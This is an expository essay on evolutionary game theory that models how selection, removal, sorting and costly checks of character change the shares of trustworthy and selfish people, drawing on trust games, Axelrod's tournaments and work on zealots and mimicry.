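# How selection changes the mix of cooperative and selfish people, and the trust between them

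## Types, trust and selection in the simplest model

Trust among strangers depends partly on what kinds of people a population contains. People can lend, hire and trade with little protection if most others keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, but if few do, these dealings require contracts, guards or family ties, or don't happen. The proportions also shift over time, because people who keep their word may prosper or fall behind, raise more children or fewer, emigrate, or attract imitators. The main field that studies these shifts is evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals. Social scientists have since applied it to customs, beliefs and moral character.

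A type here is a lasting disposition to behave cooperatively or selfishly, not a single act. A cooperator gives something up to benefit someone else, while a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up. Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another person in the expectation that they will not exploit it, and trustworthiness is the quality of meeting that expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do, and perhaps must also have the right motive. The models below deal only with willingness. The composition of a population is the share of each type in it. With two types, the share of trustworthy people, p, is enough to describe it.

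The mix of types in a group can change in several ways. One type may have more surviving children. People may copy whoever seems to be doing well, or parents and teachers may pass on one disposition more effectively than the other. Members of one type may join or leave at a higher rate, or the group may expel, imprison or kill them. Imitation and upbringing shape people's characters, whereas emigration and removal change only who is in the group. Any of these processes is called selection when it makes the more successful type more common. Selection also applies to organisations. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive competition whatever their managers were aiming at.

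### The one-shot trust game

Economists study trust with a two-player game. In *Trust Games and Beyond*, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) trace it to a version by David Kreps and to a laboratory experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, in which the experimenters tripled any money the first player handed over. In the simplest form, the first player, the truster, decides whether to trust the second. If she does not, the game ends and each player receives s. If she does, the second player decides whether to honour her trust, which gives each of them r, or to exploit it, which gives him 1 and her 0. The payoffs satisfy 1 > r > s > 0. The players meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect or a chance to retaliate.

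If both players care only about money, the second player exploits trust, the truster foresees this, and both end with s when each could have had r. Players differ in type when some also care about something besides money. Schliffke (2009), in *Personal Relationships and the Evolution of Trust*, gives every player a private number m, which reduces the satisfaction of exploiting someone from 1 to 1 − m. Players whose m exceeds 1 − r prefer to honour trust and are the trustworthy type, while the rest exploit. The number m affects how players act but not how much money each outcome gives them, and a type spreads or shrinks according to the money its members earn.

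The truster cannot see her partner's type, but she knows p. Trusting brings her r with probability p and nothing otherwise, or pr on average, and refusing brings s for certain. Trusting therefore pays only if pr > s, that is, if

p > s/r.

With s = 0.4 and r = 0.8, at least half the population must be trustworthy. If refusing trust yielded only 0.1, an eighth would be enough.

Real people follow this rule loosely. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two experiments with exactly this structure. Both players got $5 without trust and $10 if the partner honoured it, but if he didn't, he got $15 and the person who trusted him got nothing. The threshold was therefore one half. Students on average put the chance of a trustworthy partner at 44 percent in one experiment and 49 percent in the other, yet 63 and 56 percent of them trusted. Dunning and his colleagues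 argue that people feel they ought to trust, because refusing would insult the partner's character. The students may also have underestimated their partners, since 79 and 90 percent of partners honoured trust in earlier experiments with slightly different payoffs. However, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that subjects in an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser demanded better odds when a person would decide the outcome than when a lottery would, apparently because betrayal hurts more than bad luck. People do trust more when they expect a good return, so s/r is a reasonable first approximation, but a whole population probably won't switch at exactly that share.

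A fall in trust is also poor evidence of a fall in trustworthiness. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and p slips from 0.51 to 0.49. Every truster in the model stops trusting at once, though only one person in fifty has been replaced by someone of the other type. Second players can also change their conduct without changing type. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, distinguish people who are trustworthy from people who act that way because their reputation is at stake, as a seller on eBay might. Dunning and colleagues found a hint of this in the laboratory. When the decision to trust was completely private, people trusted as often as in a less private version, but their partners honoured trust less often, so some of the honesty in the less private version presumably came from the situation. Counting honest acts can therefore overstate p when someone is watching.

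### The replicator equation

To follow p through time one needs a rule that turns payoffs into changes of share. The usual rule is the replicator equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives from a comparison of one generation with the next. Write W_T for the average payoff of the trustworthy, W_E for that of the exploiters, and W for the average over everybody. The new share of the trustworthy is their old share multiplied by their relative success:

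p′ = p × W_T / W.

If they earn a tenth more than the average, their share grows by a tenth. Subtract the old share from both sides, let the steps between generations become very small, and drop the division by W, which affects only the speed. The result is

dp/dt = p (W_T − W).

With only two types, W equals pW_T + (1 − p)W_E, and the equation becomes

dp/dt = p (1 − p) (W_T − W_E).

The share of trustworthy people grows when they earn more than the exploiters and shrinks when they earn less. For a given difference in payoff, this share changes fastest when the population is evenly split between the two types. A type that is absent stays absent, because it has no members to reproduce or for others to imitate.

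The equation can describe imitation as well as births. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Schlag's 1998 result that the same equation follows if people occasionally pick someone at random, compare earnings, and copy a person who earns more with a probability proportional to the difference. Migration and removal fit the equation less well, because they may have little to do with earnings in the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, raise the related objection that the equation assumes growth rates differ only because of payoffs from the game. If cooperators multiply faster for some unrelated reason, they can survive in a game where the equation predicts they will disappear. Honest people might raise larger families, or emigrate more readily, for reasons unconnected with being cheated, and a forecast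 from the trust game alone would then be wrong.

### Strangers who meet once, at random

We can now combine the game and the equation, with s = 0.4 and r = 0.8. People meet at random and each takes either role half the time. Suppose p starts at 0.9, above the threshold of 0.5, so everyone trusts. As trusters, both types earn an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, since neither can tell whom they have met. As second players, the trustworthy earn 0.8 and the exploiters earn 1. Averaged over both roles, the trustworthy earn 0.76 and the exploiters earn 0.86.

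| Trustworthy share p | Do people trust? | Payoff of the trustworthy | Payoff of exploiters | Rate of change of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.76 | 0.86 | −0.009 |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.021 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.64 | 0.74 | −0.024 |
| 0.4 | no | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Exploiters earn 0.1 more than cooperators at every value of p above one half. Their share therefore grows steadily, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 22 units of time (the length of a unit depends on how quickly people reproduce or imitate). People then stop trusting each other and everyone earns 0.4. Because the types no longer differ in success, selection stops changing the mix. Schliffke proves more generally that p falls towards s/r from any higher value and does not change below s/r, so a population that starts at 0.3 here stays at 0.3.

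When trust ends, the average payoff drops from 0.65 just above the threshold to 0.4 just below it. Trusters lose nothing by stopping, because at p = 0.5 trusting and refusing give them the same payoff. The whole loss falls on the people they would have trusted, both honest and dishonest.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, point out that the resting point does not last if people sometimes trust by mistake, because exploiters profit from the mistakes and the decline resumes more slowly. If a truster below the threshold makes this mistake one time in twenty, the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 440 units of time.

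Deliberate goodwill does more damage than mistakes. Schliffke also considers trustworthy people who trust strangers whatever the odds, perhaps because they assume others are like themselves. In the example, at p = 0.4, they earn 0.44 on average, more than the 0.40 they would earn if everyone were suspicious. But the exploiters they meet earn 0.52, and because selection depends on relative success, the trustworthy share keeps shrinking. In this model's terms, the students who trusted because they felt they should were helping exploiters.

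The result holds even when trusters don't calculate. In *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put trusters and second players in two separate populations, each of which copies its own more successful members. If everyone mixes at random, the trustworthy share never rises, trust disappears, and any remaining trustworthiness then drifts by chance. The result does depend on random mixing. When players are on a grid and deal only with their four neighbours, trust can persist, provided that second players return a moderate part of what they receive.

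So selection alone does not produce high trust among strangers who meet once and at random. Whatever its starting level, the trustworthy share falls or stays the same. Other assumptions give different results. Güth and Kliemt find, for example, that only the trustworthy would survive if trusters could recognise character perfectly and at no cost, though the outcome is less simple when checking has a cost.

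### When the advantage depends on the mix

In the game above, exploiters have the same advantage whether they are rare or fairly common, up to the point where trust stops. In many other interactions, a type's advantage changes with the mix of types, and the direction of that change largely determines the long-run outcome. Selection is self-correcting and produces a stable mix when a type does worse as it becomes more common, and it is self-amplifying when the type does better. Tarnita and Traulsen use the ecologists' terms coexistence and bistability for these two outcomes, and dominance for games in which one type wins at every mix.

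The classic self-correcting case is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. Two animals contest food worth 2 points. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4 points. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. Against a Dove, a Hawk gets 2 and a Dove gets 1. Against a Hawk, a Hawk averages −1 and a Dove gets 0. Whichever type is rare does better, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

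Hunters choosing between hares and stag illustrate the self-amplifying case. A hunter can hunt hares alone, which always yields 3, or hunt stag with a partner, which yields 4 for each of them if the partner joins in and nothing if he does not. A stag hunter averages 3.6 when nine in ten hunters hunt stag, more than a hare hunter gets, but only 2 when half do. The tipping point is reached when three quarters hunt stag. Above that share these cooperators increase, and below it they dwindle.

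Removing a type should have different effects in these two populations. If Hawks are killed until they make up a fifth of the animals, the survivors meet mostly Doves and earn 1.4 against the Doves' 0.8. Their share then recovers, and only continual killing would keep them rare. Among a hundred hunters of whom seventy hunt stag, expelling five hare hunters raises the stag hunters' share to 74 percent, just short of the tipping point, and the share then declines. Expelling thirteen raises it past 80 percent, and selection then removes the remaining hare hunters without further expulsions.

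Removing exploiters has yet another effect in the one-shot trust game. Starting from an even mix, it would take removing about 44 of every 50 exploiters to bring p near 0.9. Trust would return and people would be better off for a while, but the remaining exploiters would spread until p fell back to one half. If removing exploiters raised p from 0.3 to 0.45 instead, the change would last, barring mistakes, but still nobody would trust.

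Sorting is any process that makes people meet or join their own type more often than chance would, and it changes the payoffs. If trustworthy people dealt only with one another, and everyone knew it, they would earn 0.8 each, while exploiters, who could deal only with other exploiters, would earn 0.4. The trustworthy would keep this advantage for as long as the sorting lasted.

For any actual population, we need to ask what gives one type its advantage over the other, and whether that advantage grows, shrinks or stays the same as the type spreads. We also need to ask how the mix changes, both immediately and later, when people sort themselves by type or someone removes part of one type.

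## Reciprocators and defectors, where the starting mix decides the outcome

Honest people gain nothing by being honest in the one-shot trust game, partly because nobody meets the same partner twice. When two people deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to how the other behaved last time, so a cheat may lose more in later dealings than he gained by cheating. How much he loses depends on how many of the people he meets respond this way. The mix of types therefore affects which type does better, and the starting mix can determine the population's eventual mix.

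### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study such dealings with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. Within a round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Axelrod compares the game to two countries with trade barriers. Each does better by keeping its own barriers, but both would gain if both removed them.

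Repetition helps only if the players don't know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other will have no chance to respond. Both therefore expect defection in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails if there is always some chance of another round.

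The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. In the examples below, reciprocators play tit for tat and defectors never cooperate. A reciprocator shows trust by making herself vulnerable in the first round, and she withdraws that trust from anyone who abuses it.

People can reciprocate out of self-interest as well as kindness. Axelrod notes that early observers of Washington found its politicians treacherous, whereas by the 1980s US senators routinely returned each other's favours. He argues that self-interest can explain this change without assuming that senators had become more honest. Selection depends on what people do and what they gain from it, so the model covers both honourable and shrewd reciprocators. However, a shrewd reciprocator would presumably cheat a stranger he never expected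 to see again.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played all the others. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit for tat, which was the simplest entry and scored highest. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from six countries, including several attempts to improve on tit for tat. Rapoport submitted the same program and won again.

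Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has defected. It won on total points by scoring well through mutual cooperation with most of the other programs, while more aggressive programs provoked retaliation.

A program's score depends on which others take part, and weak programs might not last long. Axelrod therefore ran an "ecological" version of the second tournament, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank each generation according to its score against the current mix. This is the replicator rule with points as payoffs. The few programs that came to dominate were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Paul Harrington's entry, which was not nice, did well at first by exploiting programs that failed to retaliate. As those programs died out, it had fewer to exploit, and eventually it died out too.

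Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. A more elaborate version by Otto Borufsen, designed to break out of mutual retaliation, won 31 percent. The two programs averaged 2.88 and 2.86 points per round, so a different program could easily have won Axelrod's original tournament.

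Knight and his colleagues also found that the original field especially favoured tit for tat. When they later added every strategy in a modern software library, tit for tat lost. According to a web article of the same title (2025), the best of Axelrod's entries came only 16th, and almost all the programs ahead of it had been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence that tit for tat is the best strategy. They better support the claim that a program can do well by cooperating readily, retaliating and forgiving, since the successful programs in the reruns also tended to do this.

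### The tipping point

A population of only reciprocators and defectors is simple enough to analyze exactly. Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b is greater than c, and a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Each pair plays n rounds on average, and neither player can tell which round will be the last. The table shows a player's total payoff from a relationship.

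| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator earns | n(b − c) | −c |
| Defector earns | b | 0 |

Two reciprocators cooperate in every round. A reciprocator who meets a defector loses c in the first round and then stops cooperating, so the defector gains b only once.

Let x be the share of reciprocators, and let people meet at random. A reciprocator then earns xn(b − c) − (1 − x)c on average, and a defector earns xb. The reciprocator's advantage is the difference between the two:

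x(n − 1)(b − c) − c.

This grows as x grows, so selection is self-amplifying. The advantage is zero at the tipping point,

x* = c / [(n − 1)(b − c)].

The numerator is what a reciprocator risks by trusting a stranger in the first round, and the denominator is what two reciprocators gain from each other in all the later rounds.

With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 6, the tipping point is 1/(5 × 2), or 10 percent reciprocators. Two reciprocators earn 12 each from their relationship, while a defector takes 3 from a reciprocator, who loses 1. If 20 percent of the population are reciprocators, they average 1.6 against the defectors' 0.6, and they spread until no defectors are left. If only 5 percent are reciprocators, they average −0.35 against the defectors' 0.15, and they die out. The second population is in a low-trust trap, where so few people reward trust that trusting a stranger brings a loss on average,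 and the loss grows as reciprocators disappear.

The longer pairs keep playing, the fewer reciprocators it takes to reach the tipping point. Reciprocators must make up half the population if pairs play two rounds on average, 5 percent if they play 11, and 1 percent if they play 51. Below one and a half rounds there is no tipping point, and defectors win from any starting mix. A smaller gain from cooperation raises the tipping point. If b were 1.5 instead of 3, the tipping point with six rounds would be 40 percent.

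The same calculation with Axelrod's points gives x* = 1/(2n − 3). Matches in his second tournament averaged 151 rounds, so reciprocators facing only constant defectors would have needed to make up about a third of one percent of the population to outscore them. Matches that long give reciprocators an advantage even when they are very rare, but many dealings between real people are too short to do so.

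### Removing defectors

In a population of 1,000 people with 80 reciprocators, again with b = 3, c = 1 and n = 6, the reciprocators are below the tipping point at 8 percent and will die out. Suppose a government then expels some of the defectors.

If the government expels 150 defectors, the 80 reciprocators make up 9.4 percent of the remaining 850 people. This is too few, so they still die out, but more slowly. Under the replicator equation, their share falls to 1 percent after 5.3 units of time, compared with 3.7 without the expulsions. If the government expels 230 defectors, the reciprocators make up 10.4 percent of the remaining 770 people. They then earn slightly more than the defectors and take over without further expulsions. Their share takes three units of time to reach 20 percent and about four to reach 90 percent.

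Expelling 150 defectors has no lasting effect, but expelling another 80 changes the population's long-term course. Someone who judged the policy after the first 150 would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. In the one-shot trust game, by contrast, exploiters recover even from a very large purge, because they keep their advantage as long as people trust.

The government also has to identify defectors very accurately. If 3 of the 230 people it expels are really reciprocators, 77 remain among 770, exactly the tipping point. If it is wrong about one person in ten, only 57 remain, or 7.4 percent, and the population is worse off than before. Choosing people at random would expel fewer reciprocators than that, because they make up only 8 percent of the population. Even if all 230 expulsions are correct, reciprocators at first average 0.35 and defectors 0.31, and in a small population a few chance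 events could outweigh that slight advantage.

Other changes could have the same effect with less disruption. Adding 23 reciprocators to the original population would bring it past the tipping point, as would converting 21 defectors into reciprocators. If relationships lasted slightly more than 7.25 rounds on average instead of six, 80 reciprocators in 1,000 would be enough. But in a population of 1,000 with 110 reciprocators, a decline would start if just 12 of them left.

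### How a small cluster can invade

The tipping point makes it hard to explain how reciprocity could begin. A single reciprocator among defectors loses 1 to everyone she meets, while the defectors earn 0 from each other. Axelrod argues that reciprocators can invade in a cluster, where they meet one another more often than they would if people met at random.

Suppose a few reciprocators arrive in a very large population of defectors, and that a fraction q of their encounters are with each other. They earn qn(b − c) − (1 − q)c on average. The defectors hardly ever meet them and earn almost nothing. The newcomers therefore do better if

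q > c / [n(b − c) + c],

which is 1/13, or 7.7 percent, with the numbers used above. If they meet each other in a fifth of their encounters, they earn 1.6 each on average, and their share grows even though they may be only one person in ten thousand. With Axelrod's points and matches of ten rounds on average, one encounter in 21 would be enough.

Clustering helps reciprocators because they earn 12 from one another. It doesn't help defectors against reciprocators, because defectors earn nothing from one another and do better scattered. Even a scattered defector earns only 3 from each reciprocator he meets, which is less than reciprocators earn from one another.

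In the removal example, clustering can also let the 80 reciprocators spread without any expulsions. If everyone in the population of 1,000 has one encounter in fifty with someone of their own type and meets people at random otherwise, the reciprocators earn slightly more than the defectors.

### Mistakes, forgiveness and the return of defectors

The reciprocators described so far never make mistakes. If one of two reciprocators defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns. Each gets 3 in one round and loses 1 in the next, an average of 1 per round instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting.

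When people make mistakes, those who sometimes forgive have an advantage. In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of error-prone players. Defectors spread first, then strict reciprocators displaced them, and finally the strict reciprocators gave way to players using a more generous version of tit for tat, which lets some defections pass.

Defecting becomes worthwhile if a player's partner forgives too often. With the numbers used above, there is always a five-in-six chance of another round. A player who defects once saves 1 now. If his partner forgives a fraction f of defections, he expects to lose 5/6 × (1 − f) × 3 in the next round. This loss is at least 1, enough to deter him, as long as f is no more than 60 percent.

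But when there are no defectors left, nothing keeps forgiveness below this limit. People who forgive everything recover from mistakes fastest, and they lose nothing by it as long as nobody defects on purpose. The population can therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit. A defector earns 3 from a strict reciprocator but 18 from someone who cooperates in all six rounds. If a fraction y of an otherwise reciprocating population cooperates unconditionally, a newly arrived defector earns 3 + 15y on average. Ignoring mistakes, everyone else earns 12, so defectors can invade once y exceeds 60 percent.

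Unconditional cooperators then lose the most and decline the fastest. If reciprocators still make up more than a tenth of the population when the last unconditional cooperator has gone, they recover and drive the defectors out, much as tougher programs outlasted Harrington's. Otherwise defectors take over until a new cluster of reciprocators arrives. Nowak and Sigmund's work suggests a cycle from defection to strict reciprocity, then to forgiveness, unconditional cooperation and defection again. The replicator equation alone can't produce the full cycle, because it can't bring back a type that has vanished. The cycle also needs occasional newcomers, or people who try something different.

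The effect of a large enough removal of defectors may not be permanent. Reciprocators can then take over without further expulsions, but their success reduces the pressure to retaliate, so a few new defectors may later exploit the population easily.

Nowak and Sigmund also studied a strategy that can prevent this cycle. Called win–stay, lose–shift, it repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, find the result bad, and return to cooperation. A player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator gets a good result and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators can't spread. But the strategy is poor at starting cooperation, because it cooperates with a constant defector every second round. In the example, it would need to make up 60 percent of the population to prevail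 against defectors, whereas tit for tat needs only 10 percent.

### People who always cooperate

Some people, whom modellers call zealots, may cooperate whatever others do and never copy a more successful type. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they make it harder for reciprocators to take over, because a defector earns 18 from each zealot and a reciprocator earns only 12. In the example, the tipping point for reciprocators rises from 10 percent to 10 percent plus half the zealots' share of the population. If a tenth of the population are zealots, reciprocators need 15 percent.

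Zealots have a different effect on joint projects that need a minimum number of contributors, such as a group hunt. In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, 2026), Dong, Guo and colleagues examined a stag hunt with more than two players. As Dolan explains in *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain* (2026), each member of a randomly formed group contributes either one unit or nothing. If enough members contribute, the total is multiplied and divided equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. Otherwise the contributors lose what they put in. Ordinary players gradually adopt whichever choice earns more, and they can't tell who is a zealot.

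Dong and his colleagues found that a minority of zealots makes cooperation easier to establish but lowers the level at which it settles. To see how both can happen, suppose a group of five needs three contributors for its project to succeed, and each one-unit contribution is then multiplied by four and shared equally among all five members. If two others are contributing, a third contributor makes the project succeed and raises his own payoff from 0 to 1.4. If three others are already contributing, a fourth gets back only 0.8 of his unit. Contributing is therefore profitable when it is likely to decide whether the project succeeds. It loses money when contributors are very rare, and also when they are so common that the project will probably succeed anyway.

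Without zealots, cooperation spreads once 41 percent of people contribute, and the share of contributors then settles at 82 percent. Zealots count toward both percentages, so fewer ordinary people need to contribute for cooperation to spread, and fewer do once it settles.

| Zealots in the population | Share of ordinary people who must contribute before cooperation spreads | Share of ordinary people who contribute in the end |
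|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 82% |
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 45% | none | 66% |

When zealots alone exceed 41 percent, some ordinary people always end up contributing, so the low-trust trap disappears. Ordinary people still hold back once enough others contribute. The total share of contributors is 82 percent in every row, so additional zealots replace ordinary contributors. If the multiplier were above five, each contribution to a successful project would pay for itself, and everyone would end up contributing. These two results match the new stable outcomes that Dong and his colleagues report, a lasting mixture and full cooperation. The trade-off largely holds in very large populations. In smaller ones, zealots either make little difference or consistently increase cooperation.

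Other models suggest that the effect of zealots depends on the kind of game. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) finds that a large enough minority of zealots can make cooperation spread widely in a simulated stag-hunt population. Zealots have little effect on ordinary players in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and defectors exploit zealots in the Hawk–Dove game. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) similarly reports that zealots' effort replaces that of ordinary players in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is worthwhile only while few others do it. The effect also depends on how ordinary players respond to payoffs. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012), zealots can spread cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma if people often copy others whose payoffs are lower than their own.

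Real people seem to react to reliable contributors more generously than the players in Dong and his colleagues' model. *Suckers or Saviors* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reports four studies of groups whose members could contribute to a common good. When one member contributed consistently, the others contributed more, and the consistent contributor lost nothing by it and often gained. Weber and Murnighan think the others took this person's behaviour as a sign of what the group considered normal. Dong and his colleagues' model lacks this effect because its players look only at earnings and can't recognise a zealot.

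## Honest and opportunistic traders when character can be checked

Strangers who trade only once can't retaliate as reciprocators do, and honest people never gained on exploiters in the one-shot trust game, which assumed that nobody could tell the two types apart. If a truster can find out whom she is dealing with before she commits, she can trade only with honest people, who may then earn more than opportunists.

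### A conscience that other people can see

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a conscience can benefit its owner when others can recognize it. He gives the example of blushing. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a person known to blush when lying has a great advantage in situations that require trust.

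An essay in Prospect illustrates the problem with a story from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he can't believe her because once free she would lose nothing by breaking her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could denounce the other, but few victims have one to confess. Robert Frank argues that emotions can make such promises credible. If the kidnapper could see that guilt would make her keep her word, he could let her go. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) says that Frank's 1988 book treats anger similarly, since anger drives people to punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it.

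The argument works only if others can recognise a conscience. An honest man who looks just like a fraud gives up the gains from cheating and gets nothing in return. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads. They could trade only with each other, so they would die out. In real life, investigating people takes time and money, so some defectors survive, and the more time and money it takes, the more defectors a society has.

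### The indirect evolutionary approach

Werner Güth, Hartmut Kliemt and others developed this idea into a family of models called the indirect evolutionary approach. The basic trust game already followed this approach, since conscience affected what players chose but only money determined which type spread. *From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, calls the payoffs that guide choices subjective and the payoffs that determine which type spreads material.

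Honesty can therefore spread even if nobody is honest for the sake of profit. Güth and Kliemt compare this to German and Japanese companies run by engineers, who put quality first. They think this policy was the most profitable in the long run, though it often looked foolish in the short run.

### A perfect check that costs k

Suppose a truster in the one-shot trust game can pay k to learn for certain whether her partner is honest. She then trusts him and gets r if he is honest, and refuses and gets s if he is an opportunist. If a share p of partners are honest, checking gives her pr + (1 − p)s − k on average, compared with pr for trusting blindly and s for refusing everyone.

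Compared with blind trust, a check saves her s whenever the partner is an opportunist. This is worth the cost if (1 − p)s > k, or

p < 1 − k/s.

Compared with refusing everyone, a check gains her r − s whenever the partner is honest. This is worth the cost if p(r − s) > k, or

p > k/(r − s).

With s = 0.4, r = 0.8 and k = 0.1, checking is the best choice when between 25 and 75 percent of people are honest. It helps trusters find the honest minority when fewer than half of people are honest, and avoid the dishonest minority when more than half are. Güth and colleagues derive the same limits, except that the effective cost of checking is twice as high because people in their model pay before they know which role they will play.

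Both types do equally well as trusters, so selection depends on what they earn as second players.

| Honest share | What trusters do | Honest second players earn | Opportunistic second players earn | Honest share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | refuse everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | stays the same |
| 25% to 75% | check | 0.8 | 0.4 | rises |
| above 75% | trust everyone | 0.8 | 1 | falls |

If the honest share starts anywhere between 25 and 75 percent, it rises to 75 percent. Under the replicator equation, the rise from just above 25 percent takes about 11 units of time. A population that starts at 90 percent honest falls to 75 percent in the same time.

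At 75 percent, trusters do equally well by checking and by trusting blindly, and the mix is steady when a third of them check. An opportunist then gets 0.4 from one truster in three and 1 from the others, which averages 0.8, the same as an honest person gets. Opportunists can't disappear, because nobody would bother to check in a population without them, and a new opportunist would then profit.

In this steady mix people earn 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 when nobody trusts. When fewer than 25 percent of people are honest, looking for them costs more than it earns, so nobody checks or trusts. This is another low-trust trap, and mistaken trust slowly reduces the honest share, as it did in the basic game. The lower limit is therefore a tipping point like the one in the repeated game, while selection pushes the honest share back to the upper limit after small shifts in either direction.

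### Removing opportunists and losing honest traders

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 750 are honest and 250 are opportunists. If the authorities expel all the opportunists, the remaining people trust each other without checking and earn 0.8 each. Then new opportunists move in and make up one percent of the town. Nobody checks them, so they earn 1 as second players, and after about 35 units of time opportunists are a quarter of the population again. If the authorities expel only 150, the old mix returns in about 9 units. People are better off in the meantime, but the expulsions have no lasting effect.

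If enough honest people leave at once, the honest share doesn't recover. When 500 of the 750 leave, half of the remaining population is honest, checking is still worthwhile, and the share climbs back to 75 percent. When 667 leave, the remaining 83 are just under 25 percent of the population. Trusters then stop checking, trade ends, and the honest share stays low.

That is a very large loss, but a much smaller one is enough when checks cost more.

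| Cost of a check | Trap below | Stable honest share | Honest departures that end trust (in a town of 1,000) | Average earnings in the stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 858 of 875 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% | 667 of 750 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 401 of 625 | 0.65 |
| 0.18 | 45% | 55% | 182 of 550 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | – | none | – | – |

As Frank predicted, the stable honest share falls as the cost of checking rises. The trap also grows. The two limits meet when k reaches 0.2, or s(r − s)/r in general. Checking is then too expensive at any mix, and the honest share falls to one half, where trust ends as it did in the basic game. In all the other rows, a third of trusters check in the stable mix. Cheaper checks therefore leave fewer opportunists in the long run but don't lead to more checking.

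Trusters who check also benefit those who don't, because checking reduces what opportunists earn. But they aren't paid for this benefit. When the honest share is 75 percent, a truster earns 0.6 whether or not they check. If a government paid half the cost of every check, the honest share would rise to 87.5 percent.

If checking breaks down, the honest share falls from 75 to 50 percent in 11 units of time and trust stops. The share is still well above the trap, so trust would return if cheap checks became available again. Once trust has stopped, the honest share falls further only if trusters trust by mistake. If they do so one time in twenty, the share takes another 220 units to reach 25 percent.

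So far, trusters have decided for themselves when to check, but Güth and colleagues also consider a population in which some people are born or brought up to check every time, whether or not it is worth the cost. The balance point is the same, with a third of people checking and 75 percent honest, but a population that starts anywhere else above the trust threshold never settles there. When opportunists are rare, checking isn't worth its cost, so checkers become less common. Opportunists then spread until checking is profitable again, which lets checkers recover and makes opportunists decline. In such a population, a fall in the honest share may be part of a cycle rather than a lasting decline.

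### Wrong signals and mimics

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a check that costs 0.1 identifies each type correctly nine times in ten. Trusters then refuse some honest people and trust some opportunists, so following the signal is worthwhile only when between 35 and 65 percent of people are honest. The stable honest share falls from 75 to 65 percent, and the upper limit of the trap rises from 25 to 35 percent. If the check is right only three times in four, following the signal is never worthwhile. Güth and colleagues find the same pattern for imperfect signals in general, so their main results do not depend on perfect checks.

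Opportunists may also try to cause such errors. If an opportunist can pass every check by giving up part of his payoff, he earns 1 minus that part, while an honest person earns 0.8, so mimicry earns more than honesty whenever that part is less than 0.2. Trusters then learn nothing from checks, and the population returns to the basic game.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) proves a more general version of this condition. In its model, people differ in both what they want and how clever they are. Cleverness is costly, but clever people sometimes deceive simpler ones about their preferences and intentions. Otherwise, people see each other's preferences correctly. In most games where players can punish each other, the outcome that is best for both together is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. That effective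 cost is the cost of the extra cleverness divided by the chance that it fools a simple partner.

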